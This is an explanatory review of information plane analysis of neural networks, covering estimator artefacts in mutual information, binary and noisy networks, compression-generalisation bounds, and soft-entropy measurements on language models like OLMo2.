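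Both estimates describe a rounded copy of the layer, and the effect of rounding depends heavily on the layer's width. A layer of d nodes with m intervals per node has mᵈ possible cells. With 30 intervals, a layer of three nodes has 27,000 cells and a layer of 12 nodes has more than 5 × 10¹⁷, so 4,096 inputs can easily each have their own cell in the wide layer. Goldfeld and Polyanskiy point out that in the 2017 plots the earliest layers hardly moved from the corner where no inputs merge. They also show that with intervals only 0.0001 wide, all five hidden layers of that network stay at about 12 bits for almost the whole of training. Coarse intervals don't guarantee movement either, since Geiger reports a convolutional network (one that applies the same filters across the whole image) in which two intervals per node still put nearly every example in its own cell.

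A second approach adds Gaussian noise ε to the recorded activations and measures I(X;T + ε). For a deterministic network this equals

h(T + ε) − h(ε),

where h is differential entropy, the counterpart of entropy for continuous variables. The second term depends only on the noise. The first depends on how the activations are spread out, since adding noise replaces each of the n points with a small Gaussian cloud. If the clouds are far apart, the estimate is log₂ n. If they all coincide, it is 0, and if the points form K tight clusters of equal size at large distances from one another, it is log₂ K.

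There is no simple formula for the entropy of many overlapping clouds. The kernel density method that Saxe and colleagues used puts bounds on it, with an upper bound of

−(1/n) Σᵢ log₂ [ (1/n) Σⱼ exp(−dᵢⱼ² / 2σ²) ],

where dᵢⱼ is the distance between the activations for inputs i and j, and σ² is the variance of the noise. The lower bound is the same with 8σ² in place of 2σ². Apart from the number of examples, only the distances between pairs of activations enter the formula, measured in units of σ. The noise level thus has the same role as the bin width.

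### Changing the estimate without changing the network

Suppose four equally likely inputs give a ReLU node the activations 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9. The four values differ, so the node carries 2 bits of information about the input. An estimator with bins of width 1 puts all four values in the first bin, so its estimate is 0 bits.

If we now multiply the node's incoming weights and its constant by ten, the activations become 1, 3, 6 and 9, each in its own bin, and the estimate is 2 bits. Multiplying a ReLU's input by a positive factor multiplies its output by the same factor, so if the next layer divides its weights from this node by ten, the network gives the same output as before for every input.

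| | Activations 0.1, 0.3, 0.6, 0.9 | Activations 1, 3, 6, 9 |
|---|---|---|
| True I(X;T) | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| Binning, width 1 | 0 bits | 2 bits |
| Kernel density, σ = 1 | 0.03 to 0.13 bits | 1.29 to 1.89 bits |

Mutual information was attractive for analysing layers because it doesn't change under such relabelling and can't increase from one layer to the next. These estimates lack the first property and don't reliably have the second. Suppose the four small activations belong to one layer and the four large ones to the next, which multiplies its input by ten. The binned estimate rises from 0 to 2 bits, although the true mutual information can't rise, by the data processing inequality. If the label records whether the activation is above its midpoint, the estimated information about the label also rises, from 0 to 1 bit.

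The layers form the chain that the data processing inequality requires, but their rounded copies do not, because each copy is computed from its own layer at full precision and not from the previous layer's rounded copy. Geiger describes a network with hidden layers of 12, 3, 2, 12, 2 and 2 nodes, in which the estimate of I(X;T) was lower in the third layer than in the fourth throughout training because two nodes offer fewer cells than twelve. He suggests that the ordering of layers in the 2017 plots may have a similar cause, since those layers narrowed from input to output.

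Estimates of label information can also be badly wrong, even though the true value is finite. Geiger cites a network that classified the MNIST digits with 96.93% accuracy, while a kernel density estimate put the label information in its last layer at about 1 bit. Fano's inequality implies that accuracy this high on ten equally common digits requires at least 3 bits. Geiger attributes the gap to badly chosen settings or too little data.

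### Twenty studies that measured different things

Geiger's review tabulates 20 studies that plotted the information plane for classifiers. By his classification, five saw no compression of the estimate of I(X;T), nine had mixed results, and the remaining six saw it. Six argued against a causal link between compression and generalisation, and very few besides Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby argued for one. Some of the results he describes show how little the studies had in common:

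| Estimator | Network and data | Did the estimate of I(X;T) fall? |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel density | 200 layers, tanh or ReLU, MNIST | No; it soon reached its ceiling in all but the last layer |
| Binning combined with random hashing | Small network, tanh or ReLU, MNIST | Yes, with both activation functions |
| A trained neural network, apparently without added noise | VGG-16, CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs) | Yes in deep layers, from the first epoch; little or not at all in early ones |
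| A trained neural network, with added noise | Tanh or ReLU network, MNIST | Only with a penalty on large weights |
| A model that generates images from the layer | Network with residual connections, CINIC-10 (also photographs) | Yes, at the end of training and mostly in early layers |

Geiger's main conclusion is that much of this disagreement is only apparent. Two information planes can have the same axis labels but plot different quantities, so their results conflict only if they come from the same estimator. Agreement between different estimators is therefore equally superficial, which somewhat weakens both the later confirmations of compression and the refutations.

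Geiger found that most of the estimators give lower values when activations undergo geometric compression, which can mean that the whole set of activations shrinks or that examples gather in tight clusters. Compression puts more examples in the same cells, which is the only way a binned estimate can fall, and it makes the noise clouds overlap more, which lowers a noise-based estimate. If the clusters correspond to the classes and stay far enough apart, the estimate of I(T;Y) rises at the same time, so clustering by class can account for both fitting and compression in the plots. Geiger considers geometric compression a plausible common explanation for most of the literature. He leaves estimates based on image-generating models unresolved, because a fall in those may reflect what the generating model can recover.

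He also found that the convolutional layers in these studies appear to keep all examples distinct throughout training, yet their networks generalise well. This counts against the idea that a good layer must be a minimal sufficient statistic.

Geiger still defends the information plane as a picture of geometry. The plane reduces the arrangement of a whole layer to two numbers per epoch, so it can show effects of regularisation or of a training method that don't appear in the test accuracy. It also shows overfitting, as a late fall in the estimate of I(T;Y) on held-out examples. *A Geometric Perspective on Information Plane Analysis* (Basirat, Geiger and Roth, 2021) developed this reading for binned estimates and used it to study regularisation.

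The defence is reasonable, but it removes much of the original appeal. Researchers can compare two designs by their position in the plane only if the estimator treats both alike, and a fall in the estimate has no fixed meaning even within one network. Dividing the activations in the ReLU example by ten looks like compression but doesn't change what the network does. Clustering by class would be a more interesting finding, but it can produce the same fall. To tell the two apart, a researcher has to look at the activations themselves, or at least use an estimator that ignores their overall scale.

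### Bins that adapt to the activations

Chelombiev and colleagues tried to remove the effect of activation scale. They found that the largest activation in ReLU networks could differ by a factor of 100 between layers and epochs. If the bins cover the largest value during all of training, as in the experiments of Saxe and colleagues, every activation in some layers falls in the lowest bin at some epochs. Chelombiev and colleagues instead set new bin borders for every layer at every epoch, so that each bin holds the same number of distinct activation values. They also adapted the kernel density method, starting from a noise variance of 0.001 and scaling it by the layer's largest activation.

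Fifty small networks were trained on the 2017 task for each activation function. Some of the ReLU networks compressed and then fitted, others only fitted, and in others the hidden layers barely moved. These networks differed only in their random starting weights. Averaged over all 50, the ReLU networks showed little movement. Networks with ELU or Swish, two smooth relatives of the ReLU, did compress on average, although neither function saturates at both ends as tanh does. Accuracy correlated significantly with compression in the output layer, but not with compression in the hidden layers.

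The ReLU networks compressed strongly when Chelombiev and colleagues added L2 regularisation, a penalty on the squares of the weights. The networks also kept improving on test data, and the group suggested that compression may be a way to avoid overfitting. Geiger's more mundane explanation is that the penalty makes many ReLU nodes inactive.

The adaptive bins pass the rescaling test, since with four bins the node in the example gets 2 bits at either scale. But they would also give 2 bits for the activations 0.10, 0.11, 0.90 and 0.91, which form two obvious clusters. For a layer with one node and no repeated values, the estimate is always the logarithm of the number of bins. In wider layers it depends on how the bins of different nodes combine, and Geiger calls these results particularly difficult to interpret because the bins are narrowest where activations crowd together. He finds the adapted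 kernel method clearer, since a fall in that estimate should indicate clustering and not shrinking. Taken literally, though, that method still depends partly on scale, because if activations grow tenfold, squared distances grow a hundredfold and the noise variance only tenfold.

Chelombiev and colleagues concede that their networks were small and that they had not derived their methods rigorously. Even with a better derivation, the true value would still be infinite or constant, so there would be no correct answer to check an adaptive rule against.

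### Entropy from a matrix of similarities

A different repair aims at large networks, where binning runs out of examples long before it runs out of cells. Wickstrøm, Løkse and colleagues (2019), in *Information Plane Analysis of Deep Neural Networks via Matrix-Based Rényi's Entropy*, avoided estimating a probability distribution at all. They start with n examples and calculate a similarity for every pair, exp(−dᵢⱼ²/σ²), which is 1 for identical activations and close to 0 for distant ones. They put these numbers in an n-by-n matrix and divide it by n. Its eigenvalues λ, the numbers that describe how strongly the matrix stretches space in its main directions, then add up to 1, and the entropy formula can use them as if they were probabilities:

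S = −Σ λ log₂ λ.

If all the activations coincide, one eigenvalue is 1 and S = 0. If they are all far apart, S = log₂ n, and if they form K tight, well-separated clusters of equal size, S = log₂ K. To get the joint entropy of two variables, Wickstrøm and colleagues multiply the two matrices entry by entry and rescale the result. Mutual information is the sum of the separate entropies minus the joint entropy. An earlier version needed a matrix for each channel of a convolutional layer, and the product of hundreds of them shrank towards zero. Wickstrøm and colleagues solved this by treating the whole layer as one long list of activations. They could then plot the information plane for all of VGG-16, which they believed nobody had done before.

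Wickstrøm and colleagues observed fitting followed by compression in a small network on MNIST, with ReLU as well as tanh. In VGG-16, averaged over two training runs on CIFAR-10, both phases were clear when they measured on the training images, but only the output layer compressed on the test images. In the small network, the usual rule of stopping when held-out accuracy no longer improves would often have ended training before several layers compressed. They concluded that compression may be linked to overfitting, which is nearly the reverse of the 2017 claim.

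They tested whether the estimates of I(X;T) stayed the same or fell from each layer to the next, as the data processing inequality requires. The estimates did so in every layer of the small network and in all but one layer of VGG-16. Binning often does worse, but passing this test is weak evidence of accuracy, because an estimator that returned log₂ n for every layer would also pass.

The method also depends on the width σ. Wickstrøm and colleagues chose σ separately for each layer throughout training, using the value that made the layer's similarities best match those of the labels. They searched a range set by the average distance between activations, which removes most of the effect of scale. Choosing σ this way also tunes the measurement to the layer's class structure, so an estimate may fall partly because examples of the same class have moved closer together, which is how Geiger interprets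 these results. Each estimate used a batch of 100 examples, which caps the entropy at log₂ 100, or 6.6 bits. This is also the true value for any layer that keeps those 100 examples distinct.

Later work has moved towards changing the network instead of the estimator. In *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks*, Nothnagel and Geiger (2026) write that deterministic, high-dimensional layers still often prevent valid information plane plots. They study networks with discrete activations, where mutual information is finite, but reliable estimates still require enough examples for the number of nodes.

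## Networks in which the quantity is finite

Ordinary layers preserve even tiny differences between inputs, so I(X;T) is usually infinite or constant. Researchers can make it finite and able to change during training by building networks that lose these differences. They have added noise to the activations, rounded them to a few hundred levels, or reduced them to one bit each. Information is then lost in the network itself rather than in the researcher's analysis. But these networks differ from ordinary ones, so results about them apply to ordinary networks only if the two kinds behave alike.

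### Noise inside the network

In *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2018), Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues added a new Gaussian random number with standard deviation σ to the output of every hidden node each time the network ran. The next layer receives the noisy values, so the layers form a Markov chain and the data processing inequality applies to them.

A single tanh node shows what the mutual information then tracks. Goldfeld and colleagues trained one with σ = 0.01 on four inputs: −3, −1 and 1, which share a label, and 3, which has the other. If the inputs are equally likely, the ideal values are easy to work out:

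| Stage of training | Groups the noise leaves distinguishable | I(X;T) |
|---|---|---|
| Weight at zero | All four together | 0 bits |
| Weight growing | Four separate inputs | 2 bits |
| −3 and −1 reach the flat end of tanh | {−3, −1}, {1}, {3} | 1.5 bits |
| 1 joins them | {−3, −1, 1}, {3} | 0.81 bits |

The measured curve rose and then dipped twice, at around 1,000 and 10,000 epochs. With much larger noise it only rose, because the three inputs with the same label were never distinguishable. I(X;T) therefore tracks how many clusters remain distinct under the noise, and whether it falls depends on the noise level σ.

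On the 2017 task, a noisy tanh network (σ = 0.005) compressed as its activations clustered, mostly by class. Goldfeld and colleagues then retrained it with a penalty that keeps each layer's weight matrix close to a rotation, which stops most nodes from saturating. The compression disappeared, and test accuracy was 98% instead of 97%. In the network without the penalty, test loss began to climb at about epoch 3,200 while two layers were still compressing. This single comparison on a small task goes against the idea that compression prevents overfitting.

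These networks resemble ordinary ones when σ is small. On MNIST, a convolutional network without noise made about 50 errors on 10,000 held-out digits, while noisy versions made 51 at σ = 0.1, 86 at σ = 0.2, and about 2,200 at σ = 0.5. For small σ, the activations also pointed in similar directions to those of the ordinary network. This is decent evidence that ordinary networks cluster their activations too, and Goldfeld and colleagues did find clustering by class in an ordinary network when they measured distances between activations. The mutual information results don't apply to ordinary networks, because I(X;T) is constant at σ = 0. They concluded that clustering should be the object of study, and that I(X;T), even where it is meaningful, only tracks it.

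The measurement also takes a lot of computation, because the number of samples needed grows exponentially with the number of nodes in the layer. For the small 2017 network, their theorem required 4 billion samples to keep the error within a tenth of the plot's height, but they used 4 million after checking that more did not change the result. Smaller noise requires more samples, so they sometimes set σ higher than they would have based on the network's performance alone.

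Gabrié, Manoel and colleagues (2018), in *Entropy and mutual information in models of deep neural networks*, avoided sampling by choosing networks whose mutual information can be calculated with a formula from statistical physics. The formula assumes very wide layers whose weight matrices behave like independent random ones, which is normally no longer true after training. To keep it true, they wrote each weight matrix as a rotation, a stretch along each axis and another rotation, then froze the rotations and trained only the stretches. A layer with n nodes on each side then has about n adjustable numbers instead of n². They proved the formula for two layers of random Gaussian weights, checked it on linear networks during training, and assumed that it still held for trained nonlinear networks.

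Gabrié and colleagues used networks with up to 1,000 nodes in a layer. Each input was 500 numbers generated from a hidden code of 100 numbers, and the label was the sign of the first number in the code, so the other 99 were irrelevant. They trained one network with ReLU and another with hardtanh, a piecewise linear version of tanh. In both, I(X;T) rose briefly and then fell in every hidden layer, and both classified over 99% of new inputs correctly. But compression was no stronger in deeper layers, and the hardtanh network generalised before some of its layers had compressed. In a linear network trained on another task, I(X;T) kept rising, yet the network still generalised. They wrote that the link between compression and generalisation "remains elusive".

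They added noise (variance 0.00001) only in the calculation, so their trained networks were deterministic. They admit that this choice is somewhat arbitrary. The formula still allowed a check on the estimators that Saxe and colleagues had used. In a ReLU network with random weights, the kernel density and nearest-neighbour estimates of entropy grew with the weights as fast as in a linear network, whereas the formula gave half that rate because a ReLU sets half of its inputs to zero.

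### Rounded activations

Every network on a computer already rounds its activations, usually to 32 bits. Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen (2021), in *Information Bottleneck*, made the rounding coarse enough to matter. They trained networks in which each activation takes one of 2⁸ = 256 evenly spaced values between the lowest and highest activations in its layer. Unlike with binning, the next layer receives only the rounded value. (The gradients that update the weights still use full precision.)

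Lorenzen and colleagues ran all 4,096 inputs of the 2017 task through 50 networks of each kind and counted the states. With tanh, the output layer and the last hidden layer compressed, while the earlier layers stayed almost constant near the maximum. With ReLU, only the output layer compressed. The result supports both sides of the original dispute. The compression in tanh networks was not an artefact of binning, and Saxe and colleagues were right that ReLU networks could learn the task without compression in the hidden layers. Lorenzen and colleagues say they had hoped to settle the controversy but could not.

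The 8-bit networks were nearly as accurate as unrounded ones, so they resemble ordinary networks more closely than most of the alternatives do. But I(X;T) also tends to stay constant in them, as it does in ordinary networks. On MNIST, it changed during training in a ReLU network that narrowed to two nodes, which reached only about 90% accuracy. Wider and convolutional networks mostly passed 95%, but nearly all their layers stayed at the maximum throughout training. Rounding to 4 bits made the values change in more layers on the 2017 task, but somewhat reduced accuracy. Lorenzen and colleagues took this as a sign that binned estimates had been discarding information the network needs, and they called the exact analysis "a limited tool" for deep learning.

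In a side experiment on fitting, the networks were first trained for 1,000 epochs on shuffled labels, which carried no information about the real ones. Accuracy did not improve, but the hidden layers' information about the true labels increased, most visibly with ReLU. The layers had become better at distinguishing inputs, which alone raises I(T;Y). A rise in I(T;Y) is therefore weak evidence that a hidden layer has learned the task.

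### Binary activations

Nothnagel and Geiger used the minimum of one bit per node. Each node in their fully connected hidden layers outputs 1 if its sum is positive and 0 otherwise, while the weights keep full precision. Since a step has no useful slope, training treats it as a straight line where the sum lies between −1 and 1, and passes no gradient elsewhere.

A layer of d such nodes has at most 2ᵈ states, so I(X;T) = H(T) cannot exceed d bits. To measure it, Nothnagel and Geiger used the plug-in estimate. They ran N held-out examples through the network, counted how many times n(t) each pattern t occurred, and put the observed frequencies into the entropy formula in place of the unknown probabilities:

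Ĥ(T) = −Σ [n(t)/N] log₂ [n(t)/N].

This works well when most of the possible patterns occur many times. Suppose instead that a layer has 20 nodes that behave like independent fair coins, and that N = 1,000. The true entropy is 20 bits. But there are about a million possible patterns, so nearly every example has a different one, with an observed frequency of 1/1,000, and the estimate is just below log₂ 1,000, or 9.97 bits. No estimate of this kind can exceed log₂ N. When the estimate is near this limit, a layer can lose several bits without any visible change in the plot.

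The estimate goes wrong well before it reaches the ceiling. For k possible patterns, theory says that the plug-in estimate is no longer as good as the best available method once N is small compared with k²/(log k)². Taking the logarithm to base 2, this comes to about 10,500 examples for ten nodes and 35,000 for eleven. The theory concerns rates of growth and doesn't fix an exact cut-off, but a standard approximation for the average underestimate, (k − 1)/(2N ln 2) bits, points the same way:

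| Binary nodes | Possible patterns | Underestimate, N = 10,000 | Underestimate, N = 800 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 64 | 0.005 bits | 0.06 bits |
| 8 | 256 | 0.02 bits | 0.2 bits |
| 10 | 1,024 | 0.07 bits | about 1 bit |
| 12 | 4,096 | 0.3 bits | approximation fails |

Each extra node roughly doubles the error. MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10 all have 10,000 test images, so Nothnagel and Geiger stop at ten nodes for them. For the 2017 task they held out a fifth of the inputs, about 800, and put the limit at seven nodes. Their network for that task has hidden layers of 10, 8, 6 and 4 nodes, so its first two layers fall outside the reliable range, as they note.

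### Exact values and estimated ones

Nothnagel and Geiger use the same arithmetic to object to the quantised networks. A layer of eight nodes with 8 bits each has 2⁶⁴ possible states, around 10¹⁹, and by their rule a reliable estimate would take around 10³⁵ examples. Lorenzen and colleagues reported values close to the logarithm of the number of examples for many layers, and Nothnagel and Geiger interpret these values as saturation of the estimate. They also object to earlier binary networks by Raj, Nayak and Kalyani, whose layers of 20 nodes have about a million possible patterns, while MNIST provides at most 70,000 images.

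Lorenzen and colleagues had in effect already answered the objection that mutual information is hard to estimate when there are many possible states. They treat the dataset as the whole population, so nothing has to be estimated, however many states are possible.

This reply fully answers the objection for the 2017 task. Its 4,096 inputs are the whole population, so the count is exact for a layer of any width. (Nothnagel and Geiger could have obtained reliable values for their two unreliable layers by counting over all 4,096 inputs, though they would then have been measuring partly on training examples.) For MNIST, the reply is correct only about the particular images used. A value at the maximum means that the layer gives each of those images its own state, but it is little evidence of how much information the layer would carry about handwritten digits in general. Connecting I(X;T) with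 performance on new images requires that more general quantity, and the objection still applies to it.

### What the binary networks did

Nothnagel and Geiger trained 375 networks for 3,000 epochs each, running each of 125 set-ups three times. The set-ups varied in layer widths and in weight decay, a form of regularisation that keeps shrinking the weights. The researchers measured compression as the drop in I(X;T) from its highest value at any epoch to its average over the last 50 epochs, as a share of the highest value. Some compression appeared in every group of experiments, and in a large majority the drop was at least 25%.

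This is a looser notion than the second phase that Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby described, because it counts any fall from the peak. In all the networks whose paths Nothnagel and Geiger discuss in detail, the peak was the first epoch. Random starting weights already give a binary layer a wide variety of patterns, so the mutual information starts high. In an ordinary tanh network with small starting weights, the binned estimate starts low and has to rise before it can fall. This difference is a reason not to assume that ordinary networks follow the same path during training as binary ones.

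For these networks, the paths are informative. One network with a first layer of 1,024 nodes learned MNIST to 96.8% accuracy, and I(X;T) in its last hidden layer of ten nodes dropped within a hundred epochs to slightly more than log₂ 10, or 3.3 bits, because the layer had more or less settled on one pattern per digit. In a small FashionMNIST network, the information in the last hidden layer first fell and then rose back to the value of the layer before it. By the data processing inequality, equal values mean that the last layer was only relabelling the previous layer's patterns and was therefore redundant. On CIFAR-10, where one network reached just 53.3% accuracy, information about the input fell early and faster than information about the label rose, which reverses the usual order of fitting and compression.

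### Why compression ought to help

The argument for a link with generalisation is at heart about counting. If a layer has only K distinguishable states, everything after it amounts to a table with K entries, and a training set much larger than K can fill in the table reliably. Since 2 to the power I(X;T) is roughly the number of states in common use, Shwartz-Ziv, Painsky and Tishby conjectured in 2019 that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the generalisation gap (the loss on new examples minus the loss on the n training examples) is at most

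√[ (2^I(X;T) + ln(2/δ)) / 2n ].

On this formula, one bit of compression is worth about as much as doubling the training set.

The argument assumes that the layers up to T are fixed before anyone sees the training data, but in practice people use that data to train them. Suppose two classes are equally common and a layer has a single node that outputs the stored label for each of 60,000 training images and 0 for everything else. The node carries at most 1 bit about the input, so with δ = 0.05 the formula puts the gap below 1%, but the actual gap is about 50%. Hafez-Kolahi and colleagues published a counterexample to the conjecture in 2020.

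Kawaguchi, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *How Does Information Bottleneck Help Deep Learning?*, repaired the argument by adding a term for memorisation. Write φ for the part of the network up to the measured layer and S for the training set. Their bound on the gap is

G₃ √[ ( (I(X;T|Y) + I(φ;S)) ln 2 + G₂ ) / n ] + G₁/√n.

The first information term, I(X;T|Y) = I(X;T) − I(T;Y), is the information the layer carries about the input beyond the label. It is half a bit in the XOR network. The second is the information the trained weights contain about the particular training examples. In the memorising network this is at least about one bit per image, so the fraction under the root stays near 1 or higher and the bound is vacuous, as it should be.

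The bound assumes independently drawn examples, a loss with an upper limit, and finitely many possible inputs and weight settings, as on a computer. When the mutual information is infinite, another version of the bound uses binned activations and adds a penalty for the change in loss that the binning could cause. Coarser bins lower the information but raise the penalty, so nobody can improve the bound just by choosing convenient bins. Kawaguchi and colleagues claim that compression is one way to control the gap, not that it is necessary.

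The remaining terms must also stay small, which Sefidgaran, Zaidi and Krasnowski (2024) doubt in *Minimum Description Length and Generalization Guarantees for Representation Learning*. They see no reason why I(φ;S) should stay nearly constant as the training set size n grows. If the weights retain even a fixed amount of information about each example, the term grows as fast as n and the bound never tightens. They also found further entropy terms inside G₂, which make the bound depend on the whole entropy of the trained weights, including the part that comes from random starting values and random batches. G₃ is a sum whose number of terms may grow exponentially with the entropy of the layer given the label, and the proof that it stays bounded seems to rely on an extra condition. If that condition fails, the exponential dependence that the new bound was supposed to remove comes back.

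Sefidgaran and colleagues prefer a bound based on the length of the shortest joint description of a layer's activations for the training examples and an equal number of new ones. Unlike mutual information, this length reflects how simple the encoding is, and it can take clustering into account.

### Compression, the gap and accuracy

Kawaguchi and colleagues also tested their quantities on 540 networks with residual connections, each trained on 15,000 CIFAR-10 images. They used rank correlation, which is 1 if two measures put all the networks in the same order and −1 if the orders are opposite. The estimated information about the input, averaged over layers, had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the gap in loss, so the networks with less information about the input tended quite strongly to have a smaller gap. Adding the memorisation term and taking the best layer, as the bound does, raised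 the rank correlation only to 0.86, but it raised the ordinary linear correlation from 0.21 to 0.85.

But the networks were deterministic, and the researchers added noise to the activations only for the measurement. Goldfeld and colleagues' argument implies that the measurement, and so its correlation with the gap, largely reflects how tightly the activations cluster. A small gap is also not enough on its own, because a network that has learned almost nothing performs equally badly on training and new examples and so has no gap.

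Nothnagel and Geiger instead compared I(X;T), averaged over the last 50 epochs, with accuracy on held-out examples. A negative rank correlation means that the more compressed networks were more accurate. These are the results for the last hidden layer, which has ten nodes in every case; A stands for a width that varied from 2 to 10:

| Widths of the binary layers | MNIST | FashionMNIST | CIFAR-10 |
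|---|---|---|---|
| 1024–20–20–20–10 | −0.76 | −0.36 | – |
| 120–84–10, after convolutional layers | −0.57 | −0.29 (not significant) | −0.64 |
| 50–10–10 | 0.38 | 0.77 | – |
| 1024–20–10–A–10 | 0.68 | 0.86 | – |
| 1024–20–10–A–10–20–10 | 0.78 | 0.60 | – |

In two further groups on CIFAR-10 with smaller layers after the convolutions, the correlations were −0.26 (not significant) and 0.49. On the 2017 task, all four layers had positive correlations. The two reliable ones were 0.50 and 0.55, so the positive result does not depend on the two that are out of range.

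The limited capacity of networks with A = 2 helps explain the largest positive values. A layer of two binary nodes has only four states, so these networks can distinguish at most four of the ten classes, which limits both their information and their accuracy. Without the last two rows, the correlations still range from −0.76 to 0.77. Their sign also varies more with the network than with the dataset. Compression accompanied higher accuracy in networks with plenty of capacity before the last layer, and lower accuracy in networks with little. The first kind may have been losing surplus detail and the second detail it needed, but five designs are too few to establish this.

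Nothnagel and Geiger give a similar explanation, that a layer can lose information by dropping irrelevant detail or by becoming useless for the task, and I(X;T) falls either way. The correlation therefore depends heavily on which networks are compared. In one of the CIFAR-10 groups, accuracy rose and then fell as weight decay increased, so a different choice of settings could have produced a correlation of either sign. Their text and figure caption are inconsistent about whether I(X;T) fell or rose in that group. In the MNIST network from the first row, stronger weight decay raised I(X;T) and lowered accuracy, which they found surprising and did not explain.

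These results do not refute the bound of Kawaguchi and colleagues, because the bound limits the generalization gap, not the accuracy, and Nothnagel and Geiger did not measure how much the weights reveal about the training set. The results do show that, at least for small binary networks, I(X;T) alone cannot predict which of two networks will do better on new data. It is hard to find out this way whether larger networks behave differently, because the counts are reliable only up to about ten nodes and the layers of modern networks have thousands.

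## Measurements on large language models

Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026), in *Learning is Forgetting*, plotted the information plane for large language models with up to 32 billion parameters (adjustable weights), which are far too big for counting activation patterns. They had to shorten the input and the label, and they used an estimator that depends only on the direction of the activations. They reported fitting followed by compression, and found that a ratio of the two mutual information estimates predicts benchmark scores.

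### Input, label and representation in a next-token model

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. At each position, every layer produces a list of activations, T. In the usual design, the decoder-only transformer, T depends on the current token and all earlier ones, so X is the whole context up to that point. The label is the next token in the text.

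Conklin and colleagues take Y to be all the text that follows, not just the next token, because of how the model is trained. During training it predicts every token of a passage in parallel, and later positions draw on the activations of earlier ones. Training therefore adjusts the activations at one position partly to improve predictions at later positions.

Estimating H(T|X) requires many occurrences of the same X, but a passage of a few hundred tokens hardly ever occurs twice. Conklin and colleagues therefore use short strings of one to four tokens for X and Y instead of whole contexts. In "the cat sat on the mat", with "sat" as the current token and a width of two, X is "cat sat" and Y is "on the". T is still the list of activations at "sat", which reflects the whole context.

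Even unlimited text would not give a useful exact value for the mutual information. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that two different prompts almost surely produce different activations at the last position. This holds for random starting weights and after any finite number of training steps, provided the activation functions are smooth enough. They also compared 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, and found no identical activations in any model or layer they tested. Their algorithm recovered 100 prompts of 20 tokens each without error from the activations at all positions in one layer of GPT-2 Small.

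The exact mutual information values therefore stay constant during training for strings of any length, as they do in the small tanh networks, and any movement in the information plane comes from the estimator.

### Soft entropy, step by step

The estimator comes from a doctoral thesis, Conklin (2025), in *Information Structure in Mappings*. Binning every node would take too much memory, since 50 bins per node need 50 times the memory of the activations themselves. Soft entropy replaces the bins with a fixed set of reference points:

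1. Scale each list of activations to length 1, which places it on a sphere and keeps only its direction.
2. Draw 100 reference points at random on the same sphere.
3. Take the cosine of the angle between the activations and each reference point, divide it by a temperature ε, and apply a softmax, which turns the results into 100 positive shares that add up to 1. Nearby points get larger shares.
4. Average the shares over all positions in the sample, calculate the entropy of the result, and divide by log 100, so that the value lies between 0 and 1.
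5. Average over the layers to get H(T) for the whole model.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 using only the positions where X has a given value x, and subtract:

I(X;T) = H(T) − Σ p(x) H(T|X = x).

The same calculation with Y in place of X gives I(T;Y).

The temperature matters because nearly all directions in a large space are close to perpendicular. In a layer of 5,120 nodes, the cosine between an activation list and a random reference point is typically about 0.014, so a plain softmax would give all the points almost equal shares. Conklin and colleagues set the temperature ε to about 1/√(2d ln 100) for a layer of d nodes, which is 0.0046 for this layer. Dividing the cosines by ε brings a typical value to about 3 for any width, which makes models of different widths comparable.

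A toy case with two reference points and two equally common tokens shows what the number responds to. Each token always produces the same activations, so the exact mutual information is 1 bit in both rows:

| | Shares for "cat" | Shares for "dog" | H(T) | Average entropy for one token | Soft I(X;T) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directions far apart | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.1, 0.9 | 1 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| Directions closer | 0.7, 0.3 | 0.3, 0.7 | 1 | 0.88 | 0.12 |

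At each layer, the soft estimate is the mutual information between X and a reference point drawn at random according to the shares. This is a valid quantity, but it describes a noisy copy of T, and the noise exists only in the measurement. The estimate cannot exceed log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits. The published values are fractions of this maximum, so the highest one-token I(X;T) among the fully trained open models, 0.15, is about 1 bit.

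Scaling to unit length solves one problem from the earlier disputes, since multiplying all the activations by ten no longer changes the estimate. Adding a constant can still change it. For example, the activations (1, 0) and (−1, 0) point in opposite directions, but adding 10 to the second node for every input changes them to (1, 10) and (−1, 10), which are only 11 degrees apart. The estimate would fall even though the next layer could subtract the 10.

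The scaling also discards the length of the vector, which could carry information of its own. Conklin and colleagues justify using cosines on the grounds that they are standard in language processing, that ordinary distances would require finding the range of the activations first, and that some research suggests length mostly reflects word frequency. They prefer Shannon entropy to its continuous counterpart because the continuous version has no lower limit and changes under linear transformations. However, the soft version also changes under many linear transformations, since most of them alter angles.

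Conklin tested the estimator on random Gaussian distributions with 16 to 256 dimensions, for which the exact answer is known, and found small errors. Conklin acknowledges in the thesis that mixtures of Gaussians would resemble a model's activations better but have no exact answer to compare with. The test is a decent sanity check, but its conditions are far from those in a layer of 5,120 nodes. Conklin and colleagues claim only that the estimate is useful for comparing models on the same data, not that it recovers the true entropy of a model's activations.

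### The paths of OLMo2 and other models

The Allen Institute for AI published many intermediate versions of its open OLMo2 models, saved during training. Conklin and colleagues ran 10,000 passages of web text, each up to 512 tokens long, through these versions.

In the 7-billion-parameter model, the estimate of I(T;Y), the information about the following text, rose first. As the prediction error levelled off, the estimate of I(X;T), the information about the preceding text, began to fall slowly, and it kept falling for most of training. With single tokens, I(T;Y) held roughly steady during this fall, much as in the 2017 account of fitting and compression. With strings of three or four tokens, both estimates fell. Conklin and colleagues suggest that they fell together because the text before a position and the text after it are so alike that a model can hardly compress one without the other.

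The pattern was the same with 50 reference points in place of 100, and on two other datasets. It did depend on the model:

| Model | Path after the initial rise |
|---|---|
| OLMo2, 7 and 32 billion parameters | Compresses and approaches the line I(T;Y) = I(X;T) |
| OLMo2, 1 billion | Oscillates and drifts slowly away from the line |
| SmolLM2, 1.7 billion | Some compression, but does not approach the line |
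| Pythia, 1.4 billion | Compresses |
| Pythia, 6.9 billion | Still expanding late in training |

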